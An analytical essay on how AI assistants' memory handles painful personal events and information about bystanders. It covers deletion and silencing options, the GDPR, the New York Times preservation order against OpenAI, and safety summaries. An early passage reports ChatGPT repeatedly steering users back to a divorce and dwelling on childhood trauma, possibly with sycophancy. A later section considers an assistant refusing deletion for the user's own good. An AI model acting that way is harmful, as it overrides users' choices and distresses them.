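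Facebook's Year in Review feature chose posts by how much response they had drawn, whatever the reason, as PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014) explained. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer (2014) accepted that software can't easily tell whether a picture is popular because it is funny or heartbreaking. He objected more to the lack of an obvious way to opt out, since the advertisement kept returning with new backgrounds. He proposed that Facebook show a picture only after the user agreed to look, offer "never" as an answer, and respect it.

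Replies to Meyer's post suggest that no single rule about content would have suited everyone. One person tried repeatedly to hide a photo of their late parents, but the app crashed each time and the photo came back. They called it "a picture I want to keep, when I want to go looking for it". Another, whose mother had died in February, was hurt that the album began in April and left out her death. A third was startled to see their late father in the album but shared it because it was true to the year they had had.

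ChatGPT's recap of 2025 came close to what Meyer had asked for. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the recap appeared as an option on the home screen and opened only if the user chose it. But an assistant with memory can bring up the past without a special feature, because the application can add an old fact to any prompt. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and the portrait included a wedding ring although the reporter was no longer married.

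*Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, by Harrison Dupré, retells an account that Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, gave The Wall Street Journal. After he mentioned his divorce while planning summer travel, ChatGPT steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage for weeks and months. The article also describes Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur who grew up in an abusive religious community. Nicholls says that during about six months of obsessive use, ChatGPT dwelt on painful moments from his youth.

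These individual accounts can't show how often this happens, and the model's flattery may have contributed to Nicholls's experience as much as its memory did. Unlike Facebook users in 2014, who could learn to expect a review every December, Del Rosario had no way of knowing which question would lead back to his divorce.

### What people regretted after a breakup

In *Design for forgetting* (2013), Sas and Whittaker interviewed 24 people aged 19 to 34 about the photos, messages, music and other digital possessions left over from a relationship. Twelve had deleted everything, eight had kept everything, and four had chosen what to keep, according to UC Santa Cruz's *After the breakup in a digital world* (2013).

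Many of the deleters later regretted their haste, Corina Sas says in Pacific Standard's *The Digital Land Mines of Modern Break-Ups*. They came to see even a bad relationship as an important part of their lives and wished they had saved something from it. Deleting was also painful because they had to go back through the material to find what to remove. But some were content, including one who called it "a kind of symbolic gesture of starting fresh".

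People who kept their files after a breakup took longer to recover. Some hid the files deep inside folders or behind a password, but they had set up these obstacles themselves and knew how to get past them, so they opened the files whenever they were upset. People whose partners had left them were the most reluctant to delete anything.

The four selective disposers did best. At first they avoided the material altogether. Months later, when they could bear to look, they kept a few photos, songs or emails and deleted the rest.

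Four people are too few to establish that waiting works. Nobody assigned them to wait, either, so those who could leave old messages unopened for months may have been less distressed to begin with. The interviews do show that some people regret deleting everything and others suffer from keeping everything, so a provider can't assume either choice is safe.

The people who deleted things also lost items, such as photos, that an assistant's memory mostly doesn't contain. A photo may be the only one of its kind, whereas the entry "had a miscarriage in March" contains nothing that Nadia doesn't know. But if she wrote to the assistant at night in the week after the miscarriage, those chats may be the closest thing she has to a diary of it. She is much more likely to miss them than the memory entry, so she should be able to choose separately what happens to each.

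### Five options

**Erasing it now** protects Nadia from further reminders and from anyone who gets into her account. She can't undo it, and she will have to explain again if she wants help later. When erasure fails, it is usually because it was incomplete. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* shows that asking ChatGPT to forget a fact doesn't remove it. In a similar test with Copilot, the fact was still in the original chat even after the user also removed it from saved memories. Some people in Xu and colleagues' survey had repeatedly deleted something, or asked the assistant to forget it, without learning whether it was gone. An incomplete erasure may also make the next reminder worse, because the user has stopped expecting one. One person Sas and Whittaker interviewed said that stumbling on missed items, such as an email on a rarely used computer, had made it harder to move on.

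**Erasing the memory after a waiting period** gives a user who regrets the decision time to reverse it. The system stops using the memory immediately but keeps it until a set date. Until then, a data breach could expose it, a court could order its disclosure, or a partner who knows the password could read it.

The FENCE filter's countdown lasts between a day and a week, which is long enough to rescue a conversation flagged by mistake, but the selective disposers waited months. Sas has suggested a design closer to their experience, in which software gathers everything from a relationship into a "Pandora's Box" and locks it for a fixed time or until a trusted friend gives the password.

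A waiting period can also fail if its notifications remind the user of the memory. A message in June that read "Ready to delete your miscarriage chats?" would be the kind of reminder Nadia wanted to avoid. The assistant should delete the chats without notifying her unless she asked it to, and any notice should leave out the subject.

The clearest example of **silencing** a memory is ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again", an option in the memory summary that reduces references to a fact but does not delete its source, such as a chat or an email.

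Silencing a memory suits someone who wants fewer reminders and may want the material back. It reduces reminders but may not stop them, and it doesn't prevent anyone from reading the old chats. The memory summary doesn't list everything that memory can draw on, so it may omit the detail a user wants to silence. An assistant can also use a fact without mentioning it. OpenAI notes that memory can shape the search queries ChatGPT writes, so full silencing would have to cover those queries as well as the wording of replies. Even then, it would apply only to personalization, and OpenAI separately allows limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations.

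The application could keep a painful memory out of the prompt until the user mentions the event, then make it available for that conversation, which is what the person with the photo of their parents wanted. Nadia would get no unexpected reminders, and she wouldn't have to explain everything again each time she wanted to talk.

This option leaves the information in storage, as silencing does, and depends on software recognizing when she has raised the subject. If she asks about vitamins, or what to write in a card for a pregnant colleague, the question may resemble the memory closely enough for an ordinary search to retrieve it. A strict rule would count only a direct reference to the miscarriage as raising the subject. That rule will sometimes hold back a useful fact, but the assistant can ask a neutral question, such as "Is there any medical history you'd like me to take into account?"

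**The provider could export the memory to the user, then erase it.** Nadia gets a copy of the chats, and the provider keeps nothing once its logs and backups expire. This deals with the deleters' regret better than any form of silencing, and it lets her choose what to save. She may also find her own copy easier to share. Participants in Thomas and Briggs's study said they were more likely to show others their printed books than the same Facebook posts online.

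The drawback is that she becomes responsible for the file. She may lose it, or someone who shares her computer may open it. An assistant could also regain access to it. Most major chatbots let users download their conversations, and Google and Meta now accept chat files from other services, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). If Nadia changed assistants and imported her whole history, the import would include the record of her miscarriage. Her assistant could also retrieve the file if she saved it in a cloud drive that the assistant can search.

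### Should a provider make people wait?

The argument for delay is that deletion is permanent, while the distress that prompts it passes. Someone who erases a week of messages at two in the morning can't recover them at breakfast, but if they had to wait, they could still erase them next month. The regret among people who deleted supports this argument, as does the experience of the few who waited.

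But the argument for a compulsory wait before deletion holds only if the deletion is the rash act. For the people in Xu and colleagues' survey who had overshared while distressed or drunk, the rash act was the disclosure, and a wait would delay correcting it.

A provider is also badly placed to overrule a user who wants to delete a memory. Unlike a friend who advises waiting, it knows only what the user has typed, and it has a commercial interest in keeping data that make its product harder to leave. An adult can burn a diary without the seller's permission. The user who most urgently needs information deleted may have a partner who reads their phone, and may not want to explain that to a chatbot.

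Supporters of delay can answer that software already protects people from slips, for instance by moving deleted files to a trash folder. That is a good reason to offer a recovery period but not to impose one, since users can empty the trash whenever they want. A long delay that the user hadn't asked for would also be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement to erase data without undue delay.

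The two positions conflict less once the user controls the delay. The assistant can explain once, in a sentence, that erasure is permanent, and offer a later deletion date or a copy. If Nadia still wants the memory erased now, the provider should do it after any brief check needed to confirm that the request is hers. She could also decide on a calm day that any deletion she requests at night should wait until the following evening, just as she could choose to give a friend the password.

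### Why an assistant shouldn't decide that someone needs to remember

A provider might try to justify refusing Nadia's request on medical grounds. Its assistant could interpret the request as avoidance, infer that she needs to process her grief, and keep the memory for her own good.

The psychology is too unsettled for that, since researchers disagree about whether pushing a memory away does harm, and none of them tested deleting a note from an assistant. Even if the average effect were well established, the assistant couldn't infer from it what Nadia needs. A therapist who advised her against avoiding the subject would have examined her, could notice if the advice was making things worse, and would answer to a professional body. Nadia could also turn the advice down.

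The inference that Nadia is avoiding grief would also be hard to disprove, because almost any request to forget something painful can look like avoidance. An assistant that acted on it would refuse the people for whom deletion matters most. It would also create new health information, since a note that Nadia "may be avoiding grief" is a guess about her mental state, which she would then have to find and have erased too.

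Remembered health information can be useful. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI, told Axios about asking ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. The anecdote comes from the company that sells the product, but it is plausible. It gives the assistant a reason to tell users what they may lose by deleting health information, but no reason to refuse to delete it, since Wadsworth Kaplan had wanted ChatGPT to have the results.

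### Nadia's miscarriage

Suppose Nadia writes, a week after the miscarriage in March 2026, "Delete everything about this." The assistant should stop using the information immediately. It then has to show her what it found without making her relive the loss, so it lists six items by date and type, with no excerpts: one saved memory, one chat about time off work, and four chats from the following nights. She can open any of them.

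It then asks whether she wants everything erased now, or wants to set anything aside or download a copy first. She has the saved memory and the work chat erased that day. She isn't sure about the four night chats, so she sets them aside until the end of June, where the assistant can't access them. In May she downloads one of them and lets the other three be erased at the end of June as scheduled.

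She could reasonably have chosen differently. The table shows what would happen under each option on the first anniversary, when she writes "It's a year today", and on a day in 2028 when she is pregnant again and asks what to tell the midwife at her first appointment.

| Choice in March 2026 | "It's a year today" | The midwife question |
|---|---|---|
| Erase now | The assistant has to ask what happened | It suggests what to mention, including earlier pregnancies, and she supplies the facts |
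| Erase after a waiting period | The same, unless she took something back in time | The same |
| Silence | It may have the information but avoid using it, and seem cold | It may leave out a fact that she assumes it has included |
| Answer only when she raises it | It can respond without an explanation from her, if the software recognizes the reference | It asks whether to include her history, and does so if she agrees |
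| Export, then erase | It has to ask what happened | She can check the dates in her own copy |

Whichever option she chooses, the assistant should not mention the anniversary unless she does first. Even a gently worded message marking the date would repeat Facebook's mistake. A year-end recap should also leave out anything she has silenced or set aside.

The best argument for keeping the memory is that it could help Nadia answer a midwife's questions, but this is a modest benefit. Nadia knows that she had a miscarriage, her clinic should have a record of it, and the midwife will ask about earlier pregnancies anyway. She may have forgotten details, such as how many weeks pregnant she was or what the doctor told her afterward. An exported copy would preserve these, but an assistant's summary might not.

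When she asks a health question, silencing is the worst of the three options because it leaves her unsure what the answer is based on. If the assistant has deleted the memory of her miscarriage, she knows she has to mention it. If the memory is only silenced, she may assume that a reply about her pregnancy takes the miscarriage into account when it doesn't. An assistant that offers silencing should therefore tell her that it is leaving out some information at her request and let her decide whether to include it.

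## Information about people who are not users

Nadia can decide what happens to the assistant's memory of her miscarriage because it is about her. The assistant also has a note that her brother has gone back to drinking. He had no part in creating that note, and because he has no account, he can't read, correct or delete it.

### How bystanders get into memory

The simplest way for an assistant to get information about people who are not users is from users who talk about them. Nadia told her assistant about her brother because she wanted advice. If she pasted in one of his text messages and asked how to answer it, the assistant would have his own words too. A shared file, such as a family calendar that includes his clinic appointments, can also give the assistant information about him.

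Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one person that came to involve other people. They identify five ways this happens:

- Several people use the same assistant.
- One user's assistant contacts other people or their assistants.
- Separate accounts rely on the same cache, memory or other background system.
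- A user's conversations, messages or files contain information about someone else.
- Microphones or cameras pick up people nearby.

Only the last two involve bystanders, and researchers have studied them less. Of the 123 roles the review recorded for additional people, 15 were for people a device had sensed or affected, and 8 were for people who appeared in a user's information, as Nadia's brother does. Because these numbers reflect what researchers chose to study, they don't show how often each situation occurs.

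Connecting a message archive to an assistant brings in information about far more people than conversation does. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built to imitate the paper's lead author, using the author's messages from six platforms between 2013 and 2024. The lead author's decision to use this archive affected 2,949 other people, none of whom had explicitly consented. The lead author had written only 38.9% of the 434,085 messages, and other people had written the remaining 265,000 or so. Many of these people were brief contacts, including matches on dating apps, and half the conversations had no more than five messages.

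In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages on a Mac. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that only the person installing it has to approve access. According to OpenAI, the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for them, and it doesn't automatically upload or index the archive. Chats stay on the computer by default, but if the user stores one in the cloud, material from Messages goes with it and may inform ChatGPT's memory. The plugin can also summarize whom a user talks to and what about, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*. If ChatGPT saved such a summary, it would be a derived memory about people who had only texted the user.

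Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that contacts could always take screenshots and store them with any cloud company, so the problem is partly one of trust between people. But someone who takes a screenshot picks out one exchange, while a search can cover years of messages, including confidences the user had forgotten.

Devices that listen can also pick up the speech of people who never wrote to the user. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) describes an assistant that follows a live conversation without being asked and occasionally shows its wearer a hint of one to three words, such as a name. Only about 12% of the pauses in the test dialogues called for a hint, but the assistant has to process what everyone says to find them. Removing the wearer's stored profile cut the share of exactly correct hints by about 25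 percentage points, which gives developers a reason to store more.

Makers of home devices tend to leave bystanders' privacy to the owner. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 video doorbell and camera brands. Some acknowledged bystanders, but only in disclaimers that made the owner responsible. Owners can end up in court as a result. In 2021 a UK judge ruled against a man whose Ring cameras recorded his neighbor Mary Fairhurst's property and could pick up sound from as far as 20 meters away.

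### When several people share an assistant

In a shared household, the same person can be a user at some times and a bystander at others. Suppose Nadia's brother is staying with her and asks the kitchen speaker about weekend plans. If the speaker keeps one memory for everyone, its answer could draw on what Nadia told it about his drinking. It could also mistake his voice for hers and save his remarks as facts about her.

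Chen and colleagues found research showing privacy failures both among people who shared an assistant and among people with separate accounts. Shared voice assistants revealed one person's sensitive disclosure to the next person who asked, and some systems confused speakers who sounded alike. Deleting or restricting an entry in a shared memory did not always take effect for every user. In one case, two users with separate accounts ran the same application in separate sessions, but both sessions used a cache that did not distinguish between them.

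The main technical remedy is to separate private memory from shared memory and decide which one an entry belongs in when the system writes it. Nadia's conversations about her brother would go into her private store, and the family's shopping list into the shared one. Some systems also remove sensitive details before writing to the shared store, or filter out the voices of people who aren't using the device.

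To keep memories apart, the system has to identify whose they are. Chen and colleagues warn that labeling information by person can increase the amount of identifiable data a system keeps. For example, a speaker needs a stored profile of the brother's voice to recognize him well enough to protect him. A guest mode that neither reads nor writes memory would protect visitors without a voice profile. Many of the proposed remedies are also untested. Of the 118 risks in the review, researchers had built or tried a remedy for 32, had only proposed one for 70, and had done neither for 16.

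### Why the law treats Nadia and her provider differently

Nadia doesn't need her brother's permission to talk about him. Under its household exemption, the GDPR does not apply to a person who handles data for a "purely personal or household activity", so people can keep diaries and address books without sending anyone a privacy notice. The exemption ends if the person uses the data for professional or commercial purposes or makes them public, according to the Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*. A manager who asked an assistant to keep notes on an employee's drinking could not rely on it.

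The GDPR's exemption for household activities doesn't extend to the company that runs the assistant. According to Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the law still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for those activities. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties to the people the data describe.

A provider could therefore argue that Nadia is the controller and that it merely follows her instructions. Ring takes this position in Europe, according to Liu and colleagues. If the argument succeeded, the brother would have almost nobody to complain to, because Nadia, as controller, would be exempt and the provider, as processor, would refer him back to her.

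That argument is weak for an assistant that decides for itself what to remember, as ChatGPT usually does. It is even weaker if the provider trains models on the chats, because that serves the provider's own purposes.

*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2017), a study for the European Parliament, suggests a useful test. It reviewed a proposed law on private messages, which the EU never adopted, and recommended that any household exception cover only processing that the user had specifically requested and that didn't disproportionately affect other people's rights. Under this test, an assistant could help a user answer her brother's text, but it couldn't save a lasting note about his drinking that she hadn't asked for.

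The note may also be health data, since going back to drinking suggests alcohol dependence. The provider would then usually need explicit consent, which Nadia can't give for her brother. Applying this rule only to long-term storage, which Nadia doesn't need to get an answer, is more reasonable than reading it strictly. A strict reading would stop an assistant from discussing almost anyone's sick relative, which legislators can hardly have intended.

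### Objecting to a memory he doesn't know about

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets someone's data from another source normally has to tell that person, generally within a month. The notice must include the source of the data and the controller's identity and contact details.

Applied literally, this would require the provider to write to Nadia's brother and tell him that it had information about him from his sister. It would first have to find out who he was and where he lived. The letter would reveal that Nadia had been discussing him, which she may have wanted to keep private.

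The law exempts a controller from notifying someone if that would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The controller must still protect the person's interests, for example by publishing the information instead, according to the text of the article reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX. A separate exception for professional secrecy would cover a therapist to whom Nadia described her brother, but not a general-purpose chatbot. In practice, her brother is likely to get at most a paragraph in a public privacy policy stating that users' chats may contain information about other people.

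Nadia's brother could use his right of access to ask the provider whether it has any information about him. But the note from her conversation may call him only "my brother", and the GDPR doesn't require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone. He could supply that information himself by naming Nadia, but if the provider then confirmed that the note existed, it would be disclosing part of her private conversation.

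A provider could avoid this by accepting a "blind objection". The brother would prove his identity and ask the provider not to keep sensitive information about him in any user's memory. The provider would send the same acknowledgment whether or not it found a match, so the reply would reveal nothing about Nadia. Finding matches would be difficult, though, because a search for his name would miss a note that didn't include it, and linking every "my brother" to a real person would require the kind of identity database he might also object to.

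Wellyanto and colleagues would put the controls in messaging apps, which already have a record of who is in each conversation. An app could notify the other person when someone connects an assistant, keep the assistant out of that conversation if the person refuses, and let them withdraw permission later. This would work less well for a ten-year-old archive than for future messages, because people in the archive may have changed numbers or died. It also requires the assistant to read messages through the app. The August plugin reads the copy on the user's Mac, where the app can't enforce a refusal. The controls also wouldn't cover anything Nadia types in her own words.

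### OpenAI's removal form and facts inside the model

OpenAI does have a removal process for people without an account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that anyone can ask it to stop ChatGPT from giving information about them that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The person submits a form through OpenAI's privacy portal with:

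- the details that appear in ChatGPT's responses;
- links to the chats where they appear;
- reasons for removing them;
- proof of identity, such as a government ID;
- a contact email address.

OpenAI weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers whether the person has a public role, how old and sensitive the information is, and whether it could affect their safety. It may also consider whether the information concerns a crime or alleged misconduct. No single factor decides the outcome, and OpenAI says it can't independently investigate disputed facts.

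This process suits someone who finds ChatGPT repeating a false story about them from the web, but not Nadia's brother, because the chats that mention him are in her account and he can't link to them. If he asked ChatGPT about himself from his own account, it couldn't access her memory and would probably give him nothing to report. The guidance covers information from training data and web searches, but gives no procedure for removing a fact from another user's memory.

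Facts in a model's weights raise a different problem. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, explains that a model stores information across many parameters with no direct link to the original text. A search engine can remove an entry from its index, but there is no equivalent entry in the model. Even finding out whether a model has learned a fact about someone takes a test. Staufer's compares how probable the model makes a true statement, such as a person's real profession, with how probable it makes false alternatives:

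$$s(h,v) = \big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v) - \text{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v) - \text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is higher for sentences that the model treats as less probable. Here $h$ is the person, $v$ is the possible fact, and $h_0$ is a generic subject such as "this person". The first bracket measures how much more probable the fact becomes when the sentence names the person. The rest subtracts the average effect of using similar names, $\tilde h$, weighted by $\alpha$, so that the test doesn't count a guess based only on what the name sounds like. If the true fact scores higher than the false ones, the test counts it as learned.

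Staufer tested 15 models on what they had learned about 200 people, and found that larger models had learned more and that models had learned more about people with a larger presence on the web. Nadia's brother is a private person, so a model probably has nothing in its weights about his drinking. Even if the provider trained on Nadia's chats, a single mention probably wouldn't change that, although Staufer cites research showing that models sometimes memorize rare passages word for word.

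| | A fact in the model's weights | A fact in Nadia's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who might see it | Anyone who uses the model | Nadia, and anyone her assistant or provider shares it with |
| Who is most exposed | People with a large web presence | Anyone a user talks about |
| How to find it | Test the model's answers | Read or search the store |
| How to remove it | Retrain the model, alter its parameters or block the answer | Delete the entry and its copies |

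Regulators disagree about whether model weights contain personal data. According to Staufer, the Hamburg and Danish authorities have argued that they don't, because a model learns statistical relationships between pieces of text. The EDPB holds that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, so the controller has to assess whether someone could extract the data by reasonably likely means. A written note in Nadia's account about her brother's drinking is clearly personal data. The note is technically easier to remove than data in weights, but the brother has a form to fill in only for the data in weights.

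### The user's life story and the victim's record

Nadia can't describe her year without mentioning her brother. If everyone in a user's life could remove themselves from the assistant's memory of that user, little of what remained would make sense. Wellyanto and colleagues report that the lead author prepared the message archive by hand, rereading exchanges with former partners and with friends who had since died. Those conversations were part of the author's past as well as theirs.

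The conflict is most serious when the other person is dangerous. Someone whose partner threatens them may tell an assistant about each incident, partly to get advice and partly to have a record. The partner also has a privacy interest in the record, and may say it is false. A provider reading the chats can't tell which of them is right. If the provider deleted records whenever the person described in them asked, abusers could destroy evidence against themselves. The GDPR's exception for legal claims would often justify keeping the record, but the provider would have to consider the exception before deleting anything.

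Even a refusal could put the victim at risk. Either an Article 14 notice or a reply such as "We can't remove this because another user may need it as evidence" would reveal to the partner that a record existed. A blind objection is safer because the provider always sends the same acknowledgment, but the provider would also have to keep any records the victim had saved deliberately. Otherwise the partner could get them deleted by filing an objection.

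An assistant's memory is a poor place to keep evidence of abuse. An entry such as "partner is violent" is the system's wording, and the system may later revise it. The original messages, with their dates, are more useful to a lawyer or the police. A victim who wants to keep them should export them to somewhere the partner can't reach, especially if the two share an account. Chen and colleagues describe research in which people sharing an account monitored one another's histories, and private questions about a disagreement led to a confrontation.

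### Four rules, applied to Nadia's brother

A provider could handle information about other people in at least four ways. The table compares what each would mean for Nadia's brother and for a victim of abuse.

| Rule | The note about the brother | The user's loss | A victim's record of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | Keeps his name, his drinking and later details | None | Stays complete |
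| Store roles without names | Becomes "a relative is drinking again" | Some detail, and the assistant may confuse relatives | Stays, but may not identify the abuser |
| Use only in the user's own conversations | Stays, but nobody else's conversation can draw on it | Less help with messages to other people | Stays complete |
| Erase when the person described asks | Disappears if he finds out and asks | Context that the user may still need | The abuser can have it destroyed |

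Storing everything is the worst rule for Nadia's brother. She doesn't need a growing file on when he drinks and which appointments he misses, and if she connects her email, the assistant could add inferences that neither of them stated. The provider should not apply this rule to sensitive facts about other people.

Storing roles without names protects Nadia's brother only slightly. Anyone who knows Nadia knows who "my brother" is, so the note is still personal data about him. Writing "a relative" is better. Leaving out his name also makes it harder to combine her note with one in their mother's account. Wellyanto and colleagues replaced names with codes and deleted the key, but they acknowledge that removing names can limit what a system can recall. Nadia can accept that limit, but someone documenting abuse needs names and should be able to keep them.

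**Limiting use to Nadia's own conversations** fits her reason for telling the assistant. It would keep her brother's drinking out of emails the assistant writes for her, shared chats and training. Wellyanto and colleagues base their objection to connected archives on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. By that standard, even this rule isn't fully fair to the brother, who confided in his sister, not a company. The note would also remain exposed to a data breach or a court order. The rule is still a good minimum for anything the assistant keeps.

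Under erasure on request, the provider should delete the saved note if the brother asks. This removes a standing record of his health and only slightly inconveniences Nadia, who can mention his drinking again the next time she wants advice. Her original chat should stay, because it is her own account of something that happened to her family, but the system would have to avoid creating the same note from it again. Deletion is right in his case because nobody needs the note for protection or as evidence. A provider that automatically granted every request would fail a victim of abuse who needs a note for those reasons.

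### What he can reasonably demand

Even before he makes a request, Nadia's brother can expect the assistant not to save information about his drinking unless she asks it to. If she does, it should keep only what her purpose requires, use it only to help her, and delete it after a set time. It shouldn't search her messages to build a profile of him, and the provider shouldn't use what she says about him for training.

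People without accounts can expect the provider to give them a way to raise concerns about what users' saved memories contain about them, without asking for links to chats they can't see. A person should review each request, since software would struggle to distinguish a legitimate requester from an abuser trying to remove evidence. The provider should clearly explain what it does with such requests, even if it can't tell the requester whether it found anything.

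If Nadia asks an assistant for advice about a man she knows, he can't reasonably demand to read her chats, to learn what she has said about him, or to stop her from asking. She could have the same conversation with a friend, who would also remember it.

If he already knows about the note, his quickest remedy is to ask his sister to delete it and the chat it came from. She can do this without proving anything to the provider, and she may not have realized that the assistant had kept them.

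## Who decides when claims conflict

Other people can overrule Nadia if she deletes the note about her brother's drinking, even though she and her brother will both expect it to be gone. For more than four months in 2025, a US court stopped OpenAI from carrying out deletions like hers.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging that it built its models using millions of their articles. They sought ChatGPT's output logs, which record its conversations with users, to find out how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 they asked for an order to preserve all the logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that users had chosen deletion and that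 privacy laws around the world provided for it.

After the publishers tried again, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025, to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. She noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set deleted chats aside voluntarily, and that there seemed to be a lot of these chats.

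The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most businesses that build on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or businesses whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing any of their data. VentureBeat reported that the order included temporary chats, so people who used them lost the protection they had chosen.

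Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the preservation order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order also had a practical justification, because OpenAI can delete unneeded chats later but nobody can recover evidence once it is destroyed.

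OpenAI called the publishers' demand speculative and said it broke the company's promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI had a point about scale, because the order required it to keep everyone's deleted chats to preserve evidence about the few people who might delete theirs to hide infringement.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of September 26, 2025, and the court approved this on October 9. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, and to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers listed, many of them news sites. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can open the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

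The agreement released OpenAI from keeping logs of requests sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, unless the requests came from a listed domain. Until then, the order had applied to Europeans too. That was legally awkward because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, not those under a US court order. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims, but the agreement made it unnecessary to test that. Because the exemption depends on where a request came from, a chat that a Parisian deleted that summer could still be in storage if they had sent it from New York.

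### Twenty million conversations

The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed about how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI would remove names and other identifying details from the sample. In October 2025 it offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. The publishers wanted all 20 million, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them.

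In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. It added that removing names from a chat about someone's finances or immigration status doesn't make it less private, and that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own chat logs. It also cited an estimate by the publishers and their expert that only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were specifically relevant. In a typical sample of 20 million, that would be 200 to 1,200 conversations.

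Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the logs. Chats unrelated to news articles were relevant too, because they could support OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair. OpenAI had relied on a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein considered the privacy interests in that case much greater, because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

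That distinction is fair for wiretaps, but people who ask a chatbot for advice aren't volunteering to supply evidence. OpenAI was also right that removing names isn't enough, since the details in a chat can still identify someone.

In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to block copied text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations false and said the publishers were trying to invade its users' privacy (Associated Press, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

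OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege", like the confidentiality of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege could keep chats out of court, but it wouldn't necessarily let users delete them. Clinics, for example, have to keep medical records even though the records are confidential.

### The provider's own exception

OpenAI itself also overrules users. Even when a user turns off memory in ChatGPT, OpenAI can still use context for what it calls limited safety and security purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

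OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about signs in earlier conversations that someone may harm themselves or others. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

These notes could save lives, because a question about medication doses is usually harmless but means something different from a person who said yesterday that they wanted to die. In OpenAI's tests on simulated high-risk situations spanning several conversations, the share of safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how often the model still failed.

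The main objection is that users have little control over a sensitive record. OpenAI doesn't specify how long it keeps the summaries or describe any way for users to read or correct them. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and a mistaken note that someone had threatened a partner could affect replies without the user knowing why. OpenAI may also try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, which could mean storing notes about many more people.

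Some people fear what a company might do with such information. Futurism described anger at OpenAI for reporting some users to the police. Critics worried that armed officers would arrive during a mental health crisis, and that pranksters would make threats in someone else's name. They were objecting to OpenAI's monitoring in general, but their objections also apply to a note the assistant keeps after the conversation ends.

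An exception for immediate danger to life is reasonable. It should have a published time limit, and users should be able to see and challenge the note once the danger has passed.

### Parents and teenagers

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can turn off saved memories, but they can't read the teenager's chats, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may notify parents of a serious concern, such as self-harm, without including a transcript. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, though the parent finds out if the teenager does. The controls end when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older.

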